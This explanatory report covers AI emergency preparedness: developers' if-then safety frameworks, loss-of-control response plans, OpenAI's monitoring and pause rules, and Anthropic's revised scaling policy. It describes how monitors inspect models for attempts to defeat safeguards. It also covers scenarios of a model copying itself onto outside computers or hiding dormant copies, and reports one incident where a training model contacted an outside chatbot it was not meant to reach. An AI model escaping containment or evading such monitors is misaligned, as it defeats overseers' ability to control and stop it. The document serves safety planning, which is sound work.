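Tests can make a model look more capable than it is if it has memorised answers to similar questions, or less capable if testers fail to bring out its full ability. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had not used basic techniques for bringing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason in writing or generating many answers and selecting the best, though the company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

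Developers therefore try to act before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic at first wanted its tests to leave a sixfold safety margin in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in the efficiency of the methods. If a company uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. A developer that tests after every fourfold increase needs a margin greater than fourfold, because otherwise a model could become dangerous between two tests. A sixfold margin leaves a factor of 1.5 to spare.

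After a little over a year, Anthropic replaced the number with a requirement to argue that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. In its October 2024 review, it found that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the margin, and that its techniques could not predict such distances with confidence. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The new rule probably reflects more accurately what the tests can show, but outsiders will find it much harder to check.

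The required safeguards follow from the threat model. A malicious person could get help through the company's ordinary product, or could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and remove its restrictions. METR proposed that a developer that cannot prevent harmful use should not deploy the model, even internally. If the developer cannot prevent theft, METR proposed that it should secure the model as well as it can and build no more models with the same ability until its security improves.

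In October 2024, Anthropic described the safeguards it was preparing against misuse. It would vary access by user and use separate AI models to screen questions and answers as they appeared. Slower, more thorough monitoring would look for anything the screening had missed, and staff would respond quickly when somebody found a way around the protections. To test such measures, a company can have a "red team" attack them, and accept them only if the team fails. To guard against theft, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind drew on guidelines from the research organisation RAND, which grade security by the kind of attacker it can keep out.

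Somebody must then decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Under Anthropic's current policy, staff with relevant expertise write a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. The board and trust must themselves approve the report if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards to the company's leadership, which decides. In both companies, the people who make the final decision are also responsible for commercial success, which is a weakness in a method meant to protect decisions from commercial pressure.

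The last element is the rule for halting. Anthropic's 2023 rule was that it would pause if it could not provide the protections. METR had suggested one exception, which would let a developer continue if it believed that its competitors' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. Companies would not want to make such a statement, which would discourage them from using the exception. Karnofsky also accepted escape clauses, because a rule that binds only careful developers could let careless ones take the lead.

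### The current versions

All three companies have revised their frameworks, and their current versions differ more in their rules for going ahead than in the dangers they cover. The largest change was the policy rewrite that Anthropic (2026) announced in February. OpenAI's main document is older, but in May OpenAI (2026) still called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind (2025) announced more precise definitions of its critical levels in September, and in April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains.

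| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025), with additional training rules since August 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Thresholds | Known and new chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Critical Capability Levels, with alert thresholds below them |
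| Protections | Existing protections as a minimum, with a public risk report every three to six months | Before release at High, and during development at Critical | Some before a model reaches a critical level; others may be chosen only at that point |
| Condition for going ahead | Leaders judge that the benefits justify the risks; a delay is compulsory only in limited circumstances | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The company judges the risk acceptable |

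Anthropic's promise to delay is now much narrower than it was in 2023. It applies only to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and mainly in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker. For biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, but the policy no longer contains a specific promise to halt if they prove inadequate. The company says it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced such a pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company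 paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

OpenAI has moved in the other direction, at least in practice. It introduced training rules that go beyond its written framework after July's incident and its findings about Astra, which *Path to Astra* confirmed in September as the company's first Critical model. On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a document to codify the rules.

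The three companies set similar capability thresholds, but the responses they attach to them range from a fairly firm requirement at OpenAI to case-by-case judgement at Google DeepMind.

### Claude Opus 4

The clearest case of the method working as designed is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic released Opus 4 under its third safety level, ASL-3, which no earlier Claude model had required. The company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons. But it could not rule this out, as it had for every earlier model, so it applied the stricter protections as a precaution and continued its assessment. On the same day, it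 released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older standard.

Several parts of the method worked here. Anthropic acted without waiting for proof, which is the purpose of a safety margin. It applied the stricter standard only to the model that warranted it. It had described the planned protections seven months earlier, before it saw the test results. The ASL-3 protections are still a minimum under the July 2026 policy.

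Less reassuringly, on 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that was about to apply. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, so its security did not have to stop a skilled employee from stealing the model. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that this was more likely to happen through a general way around the restrictions than through theft, and that few employees could have stolen the model anyway. This reasoning fits the threat model and may well be right. But an early commitment is meant to stop a company from adjusting its requirements just before they take effect, even if the adjustment is sensible.

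The decision also did not test the promise to halt, because the protections were ready and Anthropic could keep its commitment and release the model on the same day. Claude Opus 4 is therefore good evidence that an if-then commitment can make a company prepare, but weak evidence that it can get one to stop.

### Dangers that nobody listed

Supporters of if-then commitments admit that these commitments cover only the capabilities on the list. Karnofsky wrote that the most important risks may not be those that get attention today, and may include "risks that no one has thought of yet". The lists also change with opinion. OpenAI's first framework had four tracked categories, including persuasion. The 2025 version dropped persuasion and has three, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

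A list can also include a capability too early. METR's second example in 2023, after biological weapons, was a model that could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. Anthropic made this a threshold in its first policy, partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the danger. A year later it decided that the ability, at the level specified, did not justify stricter protections, and turned the threshold into a signal for further tests. In the same revision, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they "may miss emerging risks". The new approach lets testers look more widely, but they still compare what they find with thresholds for named capabilities.

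Karnofsky responds that perfect foresight is unnecessary, because different dangers often call for the same protections. Strong security around a model's weights, for example, would probably help with many risks that nobody has identified. This argument is plausible for protections against theft, but much less convincing for systems that screen for questions about weapons, which may not recognise anything else as dangerous. A shared protection also helps only if some listed capability has already led the developer to install it.

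Karnofsky also argues that if-then commitments are much better suited to dangers a developer can feasibly prevent than to harms that build up through many small incidents. For those harms, he thinks it may be better to notice what is happening and react. An if-then commitment can keep a model in the laboratory until its protections are ready, but it contains few instructions for staff in the hours after those protections have failed.

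## The view that plans should fix roles and powers, whatever the capability

During an emergency, staff may not know which AI capability they are dealing with. Supporters of capability-independent plans want staff to be able to act anyway. Such a plan sets out who is in charge, what they may do and what they do first, whatever capability caused the emergency. American stock exchanges already have a similar rule. They normally stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, whether the cause is a war, a failing bank or a faulty computer program. Traders can use the pause to find out what is happening.

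Dangerous AI capabilities have similar requirements, although their consequences, unlike those of the disasters that hospitals plan for, may not be similar. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, production facilities and electric power. A model that helps design a pathogen and a model that breaks into a bank do different kinds of harm, but shutting down the computers they run on stops both. A developer that controls those computers can therefore begin its response by shutting them down, before it knows what has gone wrong.

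This is a good argument while the model runs only inside the developer's company. It is much weaker once a user has received dangerous instructions or a thief has copied the model's weights, since the developer cannot undo either by switching off its own machines.

### Answers agreed before the crisis

Like Karnofsky, Mengesha argues that people who disagree about a risk can still plan a response to it, but Mengesha focuses on several organisations acting at once. Each needs to know what would prompt the others to act and how they would reach a decision after a warning.

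Part of the evidence comes from experiments on climate cooperation, in which players contribute to a common fund and all lose heavily if the total falls short of a threshold. When players don't know the exact threshold, contributions collapse, even among people who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. Mengesha attributes this to doubt about what the others will do, and expects AI developers to underinvest in safety for the same reason. Publishing response plans would reduce that doubt but would not reveal where the dangerous threshold lies, so the experiments only partly support publication as a remedy.

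Other fields have reduced the doubt with standing arrangements. In the United States, a designated agency for each critical sector brings owners and operators together through permanent channels. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain warning signs within a fixed time, while the facts are still uncertain. Neither arrangement depends on predicting the next emergency, and a country can report a new disease through the same channel as an old one. But people have had decades to practice using these systems, many of which were created in response to disasters. Mengesha argues that AI developers and governments don't have time to learn this way, because the potential harm is growing and the time to respond is shrinking.

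Mengesha tentatively proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent technical panel with rotating members would write a library of emergencies. Frontier developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for these emergencies, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The filings would be dated and follow a standard form, so that the registry could compare them, point out gaps and overlaps, and suggest improvements. The scenarios could be widely available, with access to the filings limited to the authority and the organisations concerned.

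Suppose the comparison used a scenario in which a model has copied itself onto rented computers outside its developer's control. The developer plans to ask the cloud provider to shut those computers down within an hour. The cloud provider plans to act only on a government order, and the responsible agency has filed no plan. The model would keep running, even though each organisation might consider its own plan sensible.

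To discourage empty promises, Mengesha suggests that participants put up a bond or take out an insurance instrument that they would forfeit if their declared trigger occurred and they did not act. Breaking a response plan would then cost money, which would make the plan a full pre-commitment. Good filings could earn lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. The registry would also give each participant a score, updated over time, that would affect how often auditors visited and how much capital the participant had to hold.

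A developer can protect its bond money by declaring a trigger that is unlikely to occur. The rewards for good filings are supposed to counter this, but their effect depends heavily on how well the panel judges quality. The registry is also only partly capability-independent, because somebody has to write the scenarios. For a capability that no one has imagined, the registry would help mainly because the participants already knew one another's powers, contacts and likely delays.

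### Plans for losing control of a model

Most of the work on general AI emergencies concerns loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and is hard or impossible to bring back under it. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Experts also did not agree on which capabilities could lead to an incident or which warning signs were best. The report recommends that developers write well-defined escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly, and prepare containment measures that are "rapid and flexible".

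A response must be fast because containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. It must also be flexible, since nobody can be sure which measure will work, and Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and other ordinary security tools may be insufficient. A developer that waited for agreement on which capabilities are dangerous would lose the time when containment is easiest.

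Gruetzemacher divides the response into two steps. Containment stops the system from operating freely, and neutralisation removes the threat before anyone lifts the restrictions. If staff skip neutralisation, they return to the situation they were in before containment. The measures fall into three classes. In the mildest, an operator isolates a system or uses an automatic kill switch. In the middle class, authorities shut down parts of a network or cut off computing power. In the most severe, they shut down electricity or production and accept catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. A developer acting alone can do little beyond the mildest measures.

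Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published a loss-of-control playbook in 2025. Gruetzemacher calls it thorough and more specific than other proposals, and builds on its way of classifying incidents.

The US government has since defined such incidents without naming a capability. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions. It covers a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. The action could be a break-in, an unauthorised payment or the movement of a machine. A separate category covers near-misses, so that organisations can learn from events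 that nearly became incidents.

With this definition, staff can recognise an incident from what an agent did, even if they cannot explain how it was able to do it. The definition leaves out misuse, because an agent that follows a criminal's instructions exactly has not caused a control incident, however dangerous the result. A developer that relied on this definition alone would have no general plan for a model that gives ordinary users a new kind of harmful help.

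China has taken a broader approach by adding AI to its existing system for disasters. Its Emergency Response Law sets out four phases, in which officials try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, watch for warning signs, respond and rescue people, and help the affected area recover and rebuild. They have used this sequence for natural disasters, serious accidents and public health emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that a national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

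In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee published guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI. Under the guidelines, companies should prepare for emergencies, monitor their models continuously, respond quickly to incidents, and review their response afterwards. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, including cyberattacks and tampering with models, and four levels of severity. But Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese regulation still deals mainly with harmful content and security breaches rather than catastrophes. They want developers to add capability thresholds to the preparation and monitoring phases. One plan could therefore combine China's general sequence with the if-then commitments of Western companies.

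### What a general plan would contain

None of these proposals is a complete plan for a frontier developer, but together they supply most of the parts.

The company would need a duty officer with the authority to stop work without asking anyone, much as the director on call at an English hospital can commit staff and equipment. Someone would have to hold the post at every hour, with a named deputy. The officer should be able to stop a job on weak evidence, because early evidence will usually be weak. It would be sensible to give someone else the power to restart work, so that the officer does not have to both defend the decision to stop and judge its results.

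The officer would also need ways to restrict access without stopping everything. These could include disconnecting a single job from the network, stopping every job that uses the model, and withdrawing the model from employees or customers. Engineers have to build these controls in advance. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organisations route an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway and build mechanisms to rapidly block, contain or terminate its activity. They also recommend attacking the controls in tests before relying on them, on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses.

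The company needs a contact list to involve outside organisations in its response. The list should cover cloud providers, other developers, the relevant government agencies and any organisation whose systems the model can reach, with a substitute for each person. An outside company may notice an incident before the developer does, so NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a channel for affected parties to report incidents.

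Drafting notices in advance would save time and prevent some bad decisions. The agencies' last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The law already requires some incident reports. A company can write most of each message beforehand. It can leave the cause blank and still state which systems are affected, what it has stopped, what the recipient should do and when the next message will come. The American emergency orders of the 1950s had cover sheets listing the conditions for signing them, and a company could attach a similar sheet to its notices.

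The rule for restarting is the hardest part to write. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that an organisation verify and strengthen its containment before agents resume work. OpenAI wants developers eventually to produce a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, before they continue a major training run. It calls this an aspiration, since new abilities make such arguments hard to complete. A general plan must also cover the possibility that nobody ever explains what happened, because otherwise the pressure to resume will grow every day without any new evidence. The plan could allow the model to run only under much stricter isolation, or require the company to abandon it.

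Several unrelated jobs might start producing the same strange output at two in the morning, one that nobody understands and no safety framework mentions. Staff following a narrow plan would first have to decide whether the behaviour belonged to a listed danger. Under a general plan, the duty officer would stop the affected jobs, disconnect the others that use the model, preserve the records and call the people on the list. If the cause turned out to be a harmless data error, the company would have lost a night's work.

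### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's August 2026 rule is a partial working example of such a plan. It requires teams to pause flagged activity that they cannot clear within 30 minutes. Because stopping is the default, staff can follow the rule without understanding the capability behind the alarm.

Several layers of monitoring come before the alarm. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. According to OpenAI, they look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. These are all behaviours rather than capabilities, so a model could set off the alarm with an ability that nobody had tested for. A harmful ability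 that involved none of these behaviours might go unnoticed.

The rule covers much of OpenAI's work but not all of it. In August, the company required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring flags a concern, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to clear the most serious alerts. A model could therefore run for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, even if the company meets both deadlines.

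OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a faster way to stop models, which the company added in November. A central system tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. At the end of that hour, the halt would add only about 1% to the total time. The delay arises because the computers store each job's permission to run for a short time before checking it again, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The system works on the computers that run the models, so it does not depend on each researcher having written a stop function into a program. If Control Room itself fails, the models' output stops too, which is the right default because the controls may also be broken in an emergency.

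OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers a model's progress from training to public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that if a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. Before employees can use a research model, and again before the public can, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review.

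OpenAI also set terms for responding to incidents. It will investigate any safeguard failure, even if it did no harm, and tell the public when possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported in September that the company was introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. These terms assign roles without reference to any capability, but "possible and appropriate" gives the company a lot of discretion not to disclose incidents.

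An incident on 20 September shows why an automatic pause may matter more than a fast switch. A model in training contacted a chatbot outside OpenAI, which it should not have been able to do. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers. A 35-second switch saves little time if people need hours to decide whether to use it. Under the terms published in November, the same event should stop the job automatically.

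### Choosing a plan when nobody knows the odds

A general rule will sometimes stop work unnecessarily, so a developer needs some way to judge whether the rule is worth the interruptions. Robust Decision Making is one way to do this without an agreed forecast. Analysts test each plan against many plausible futures, and when they find conditions in which a plan does badly, they try to repair it and test it again. Mengesha explains that they ask which actions hold up across many futures and which trade-offs people will accept, instead of asking what will happen.

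To illustrate the reasoning, suppose an alarm has sounded and the company can follow one of three plans. Under a narrow rule, it applies prepared protections if the model has reached a listed threshold and otherwise continues work. Under a general hold, it pauses the affected activity and restricts the model until staff understand the problem. Under a full halt, it stops all work on frontier models. The alarm may indicate a listed danger, an unlisted danger or no danger. The table gives an invented loss for each combination of plan and situation, where higher numbers are worse.

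| Plan | Listed danger | Unlisted danger | False alarm | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule | 5 | 90 | 0 | 80 |
| General hold | 15 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Full halt | 10 | 10 | 60 | 60 |

Analysts often compare plans by their regret, which is a plan's loss minus the loss from the best plan for the same situation. If the danger is unlisted, the best plan is the full halt, with a loss of 10. The narrow rule has a loss of 90 and a regret of 80, while the hold has a loss of 30 and a regret of 20. In a false alarm, the narrow rule is best because it has no loss, and the hold has a regret of 10 and the full halt a regret of 60. The hold's worst regret, 20, is the smallest of the three, so a company that wants to avoid a very bad mistake would choose it.

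The test has an obvious weakness, because it takes no account of probability. It would favour the hold even if an unlisted danger were a one-in-a-million event. Suppose, then, that the company gives a listed danger a 10% chance once the alarm has sounded, and writes *p* for the chance of an unlisted danger. The chance of a false alarm is 0.9 − *p*. The expected losses, which weight each loss by its probability, are:

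- Narrow rule: 0.1 × 5 + 90*p* = 0.5 + 90*p*
- General hold: 0.1 × 15 + 30*p* + 10(0.9 − *p*) = 10.5 + 20*p*
- Full halt: 0.1 × 10 + 10*p* + 60(0.9 − *p*) = 55 − 50*p*

The hold beats the narrow rule when 10.5 + 20*p* is less than 0.5 + 90*p*, which means that *p*, the chance of an unlisted danger, must be greater than 1/7, or about 14%. The full halt becomes the best choice only when *p* is above roughly 64%. People who disagree about the probability may therefore still agree on the plan. Someone who puts *p* at 20% and someone who puts it at 50% would both choose the hold, while someone who puts it at 5% would prefer the narrow rule.

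How high *p* must be to justify a hold depends heavily on the cost of a false alarm. If the company can check and restart its jobs smoothly enough that a mistaken hold costs 5 instead of 10, the hold beats the narrow rule once *p* exceeds about 8.5%. If a mistaken hold costs 20, *p* has to exceed about 24%. Spending money on saving work in progress and restarting it safely therefore makes caution easier to justify. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that whole societies will be readier to order an emergency shutdown if they have prepared to live through one.

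A real analysis would vary many more conditions, such as how long the monitors took to notice, how many customers depended on the model and whether a copy of it had left the company. The hold would probably do badly in every future where a copy had already left. The analysts could then add an agreement with cloud providers and run the test again.

The most questionable number in the table is the loss of 30 for the hold under an unlisted danger, because nobody can measure how well a plan works against a danger nobody can describe. The figure is based on the assumption that pausing a model usually limits the harm, which depends on the model still needing computers that the company controls. A sceptic who thinks the hold would do almost nothing could replace 30 with 80. The hold would then have a worst regret of 70, and the full halt would have the lowest, at 60.

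### Whether general plans are too vague to act on

Critics can object that a plan for every emergency may not tell anyone what to do in a particular one. The Berlin plan of 1961 had this fault in its final phase, where vague wording hid a dispute about nuclear weapons. A company could likewise promise to "take appropriate measures" and then claim to have kept the promise whatever it did. Mengesha suggests that companies might prefer such wording because exact triggers reduce managers' discretion and expose trade-offs, while ambiguity preserves a company's bargaining power with regulators and competitors. A bond that the company would forfeit for breaking its promise would not help, since nobody could prove that it had failed to act.

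Gruetzemacher argues that a single response framework is not enough, and distinguishes accidental loss of control from adversarial loss of control, in which a system intentionally works against its operators. Circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly suit accidents, because breaking the connection that caused the danger ends it. An adversarial system may adapt, hide dormant copies and wait for the restrictions to end, so a quick reset could be the wrong response. People would instead have to escalate deliberately and keep checking that the system was still contained.

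Supporters can reply that a plan may be general about causes and exact about actions. The stock market rule specifies a 7% fall and a 15-minute halt, and OpenAI's specifies which teams to page and how long they have. Without knowing what the model can do, an outsider with access to the records could check whether staff met the deadline. Isolating the affected system is a reasonable first step in both of Gruetzemacher's cases. The plan can require staff to keep it isolated until they have ruled out an adversarial system, and then direct them to more specific instructions. A developer can also adopt a general plan and keep its capability thresholds, as English hospitals keep specific plans alongside their general ones.

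The reply is convincing for the first hours of an emergency that starts on the developer's own computers, but less so for harms that build up slowly. Mengesha mentions psychological harm to vulnerable people from long-term use of AI models, which might never trigger an alarm for a duty officer to answer. A general plan can give someone the job of watching for such harm, but "pause the activity" is a poor instruction for harm that arises from millions of ordinary conversations.

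An exact rule can also set the bar for stopping too low, which produces false alarms, or too high, which lets harm continue unnoticed. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a rule's credibility and create pressure to relax it. A company that has stopped work ten times for nothing will have a fairly good argument for changing its plan, and it may make that argument shortly before the next alarm.

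## The view that developers must stay free to revise their commitments

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if it could not provide adequate protections. It withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, led the rewrite. The company's explanation is the most detailed case so far for letting developers change their commitments as they learn more and their competitors advance.

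### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic had expected its thresholds to show clearly when a model had become dangerous. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon from start to finish, the company would add protections and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. But Anthropic found the tests inconclusive. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, and those results were ambiguous too. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

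Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for AI research. Under its earlier policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one.

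This is good evidence that the thresholds were hard to apply, but weaker evidence for withdrawing the promise. Anthropic had been just as unsure about Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and had applied the stricter protections as a precaution. Anthropic answers that such precautions cover only its own models, and that a company unsure of the danger cannot easily persuade others to act.

Some protections may also be impossible for any single company to provide. In 2023, Anthropic left its higher safety levels largely undefined and hoped that governments would be helping by the time its models reached those levels. It now says that governments have moved slowly, and it cites a RAND report which found that the highest grade of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its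 higher levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

However, the old promise required Anthropic to stop if it could not build the protections, not to build impossible ones. A company can always stop, so the argument depends on how serious the consequences of stopping would be.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the disadvantage of pausing alone as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all acted but anyone who acts alone loses. If one careful developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

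Commentators disagree about how much a developer would lose by falling behind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, for instance because they compete for the same recruits. He concedes that leading also accelerates the field, and that a company in second place can still have some of this influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses both concessions against him. Mowshowitz believes that the safety practices Anthropic spreads are inadequate, and argues that spreading them therefore does not make up for speeding up the race.

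GovAI reports another argument for the change. Declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would have forced Anthropic to install very costly protections or pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. This problem affects every if-then commitment in which the developer judges whether its own model has reached the threshold. Anthropic removed the problem by making the consequences milder, but it could instead have let outsiders make that judgment.

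### What replaced it

Anthropic now keeps one list of what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and another of what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve existing protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
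| Help with new weapons | Apply protections of the same strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security that could resist most hostile states |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors them | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely |
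| Automated research | Ambitious security projects, full records of critical development work and systematic tests of the models' behaviour | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, the models themselves and malicious insiders, including the chief executive |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, but doesn't guarantee it. Its promises differ most from its recommendations on automated research, where it promises a good deal of work but no particular level of safety.

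Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap turns some of the plans into dated goals. These are public targets rather than firm commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress. The company says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its protections against weapons misuse at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Other goals were easier. One, which the company had met by April, only required it to start ambitious security projects.

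Anthropic's regular Risk Reports cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The company has to explain whether its models' benefits justify their risks, and to say if it thinks the risks are high in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one limitation of its analysis that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

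Anthropic must obtain outside review of a report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if the report covers a model that has reached the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers must be experienced in testing for dangerous capabilities and have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete text, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But they receive the report only around the time that it goes to the board, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, so they could publish a serious objection after the company has already gone ahead.

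Anthropic still promises to delay in the two situations described earlier, when it has a clear lead or when its protections are weaker than those of all its closest competitors. Both situations involve models that have reached the automated research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company said in November it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If Anthropic is ahead, its duty to delay ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If a single competitor introduces a much better protection at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

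Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July:

- Version 3.1 (2 April) made explicit that the company may pause whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy does not require it to.
- Version 3.2 (29 April) allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review and gave it a veto over the choice of reviewers.
- Version 3.3 (26 May) revised the threshold for new weapons.
- Version 3.4 (8 July), now in force, obliged the company to disclose when it has removed something from a public report. It also reduced the number of staff who must receive the complete text, from all employees with regular clearance to at least 200.

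Version 3.4 also changed the automated research threshold. Anthropic would not consider it met if AI tools made research dramatically faster but other factors slowed it by as much, leaving overall progress steady. The company says the threshold has been difficult to define in practice. These amendments strengthened outside scrutiny in some respects, but anyone who wanted to hold Anthropic to its policy had to follow five versions in less than five months.

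### The dispute over the dropped pause

Many people had understood the original promise as unconditional, and the wording of an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was strict. The company could deploy or even store a model only if the model was sufficiently far from every threshold or had the required safeguards in place. But as GovAI points out, the policy had always included an exception. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version, published in 2024, broadened the exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic also pressed the American government to act.

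Karnofsky expected the change to upset people. In a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but that it had been easy to get the impression the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any pleas for release, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Anthropic had nobody to refuse it in this way, because its own board could approve a new policy.

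GovAI's analysis is more favourable to Anthropic than most of these complaints, though its first reaction was rather negative. It describes three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer more transparency. GovAI prefers the third option because it thinks honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company will not follow. GovAI had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

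The temptation in the second option remains, however, because Anthropic can still justify going ahead by comparing its models with those of its competitors. To do so, it must get approval from its board and trust, and publish what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements are useful checks on the argument.

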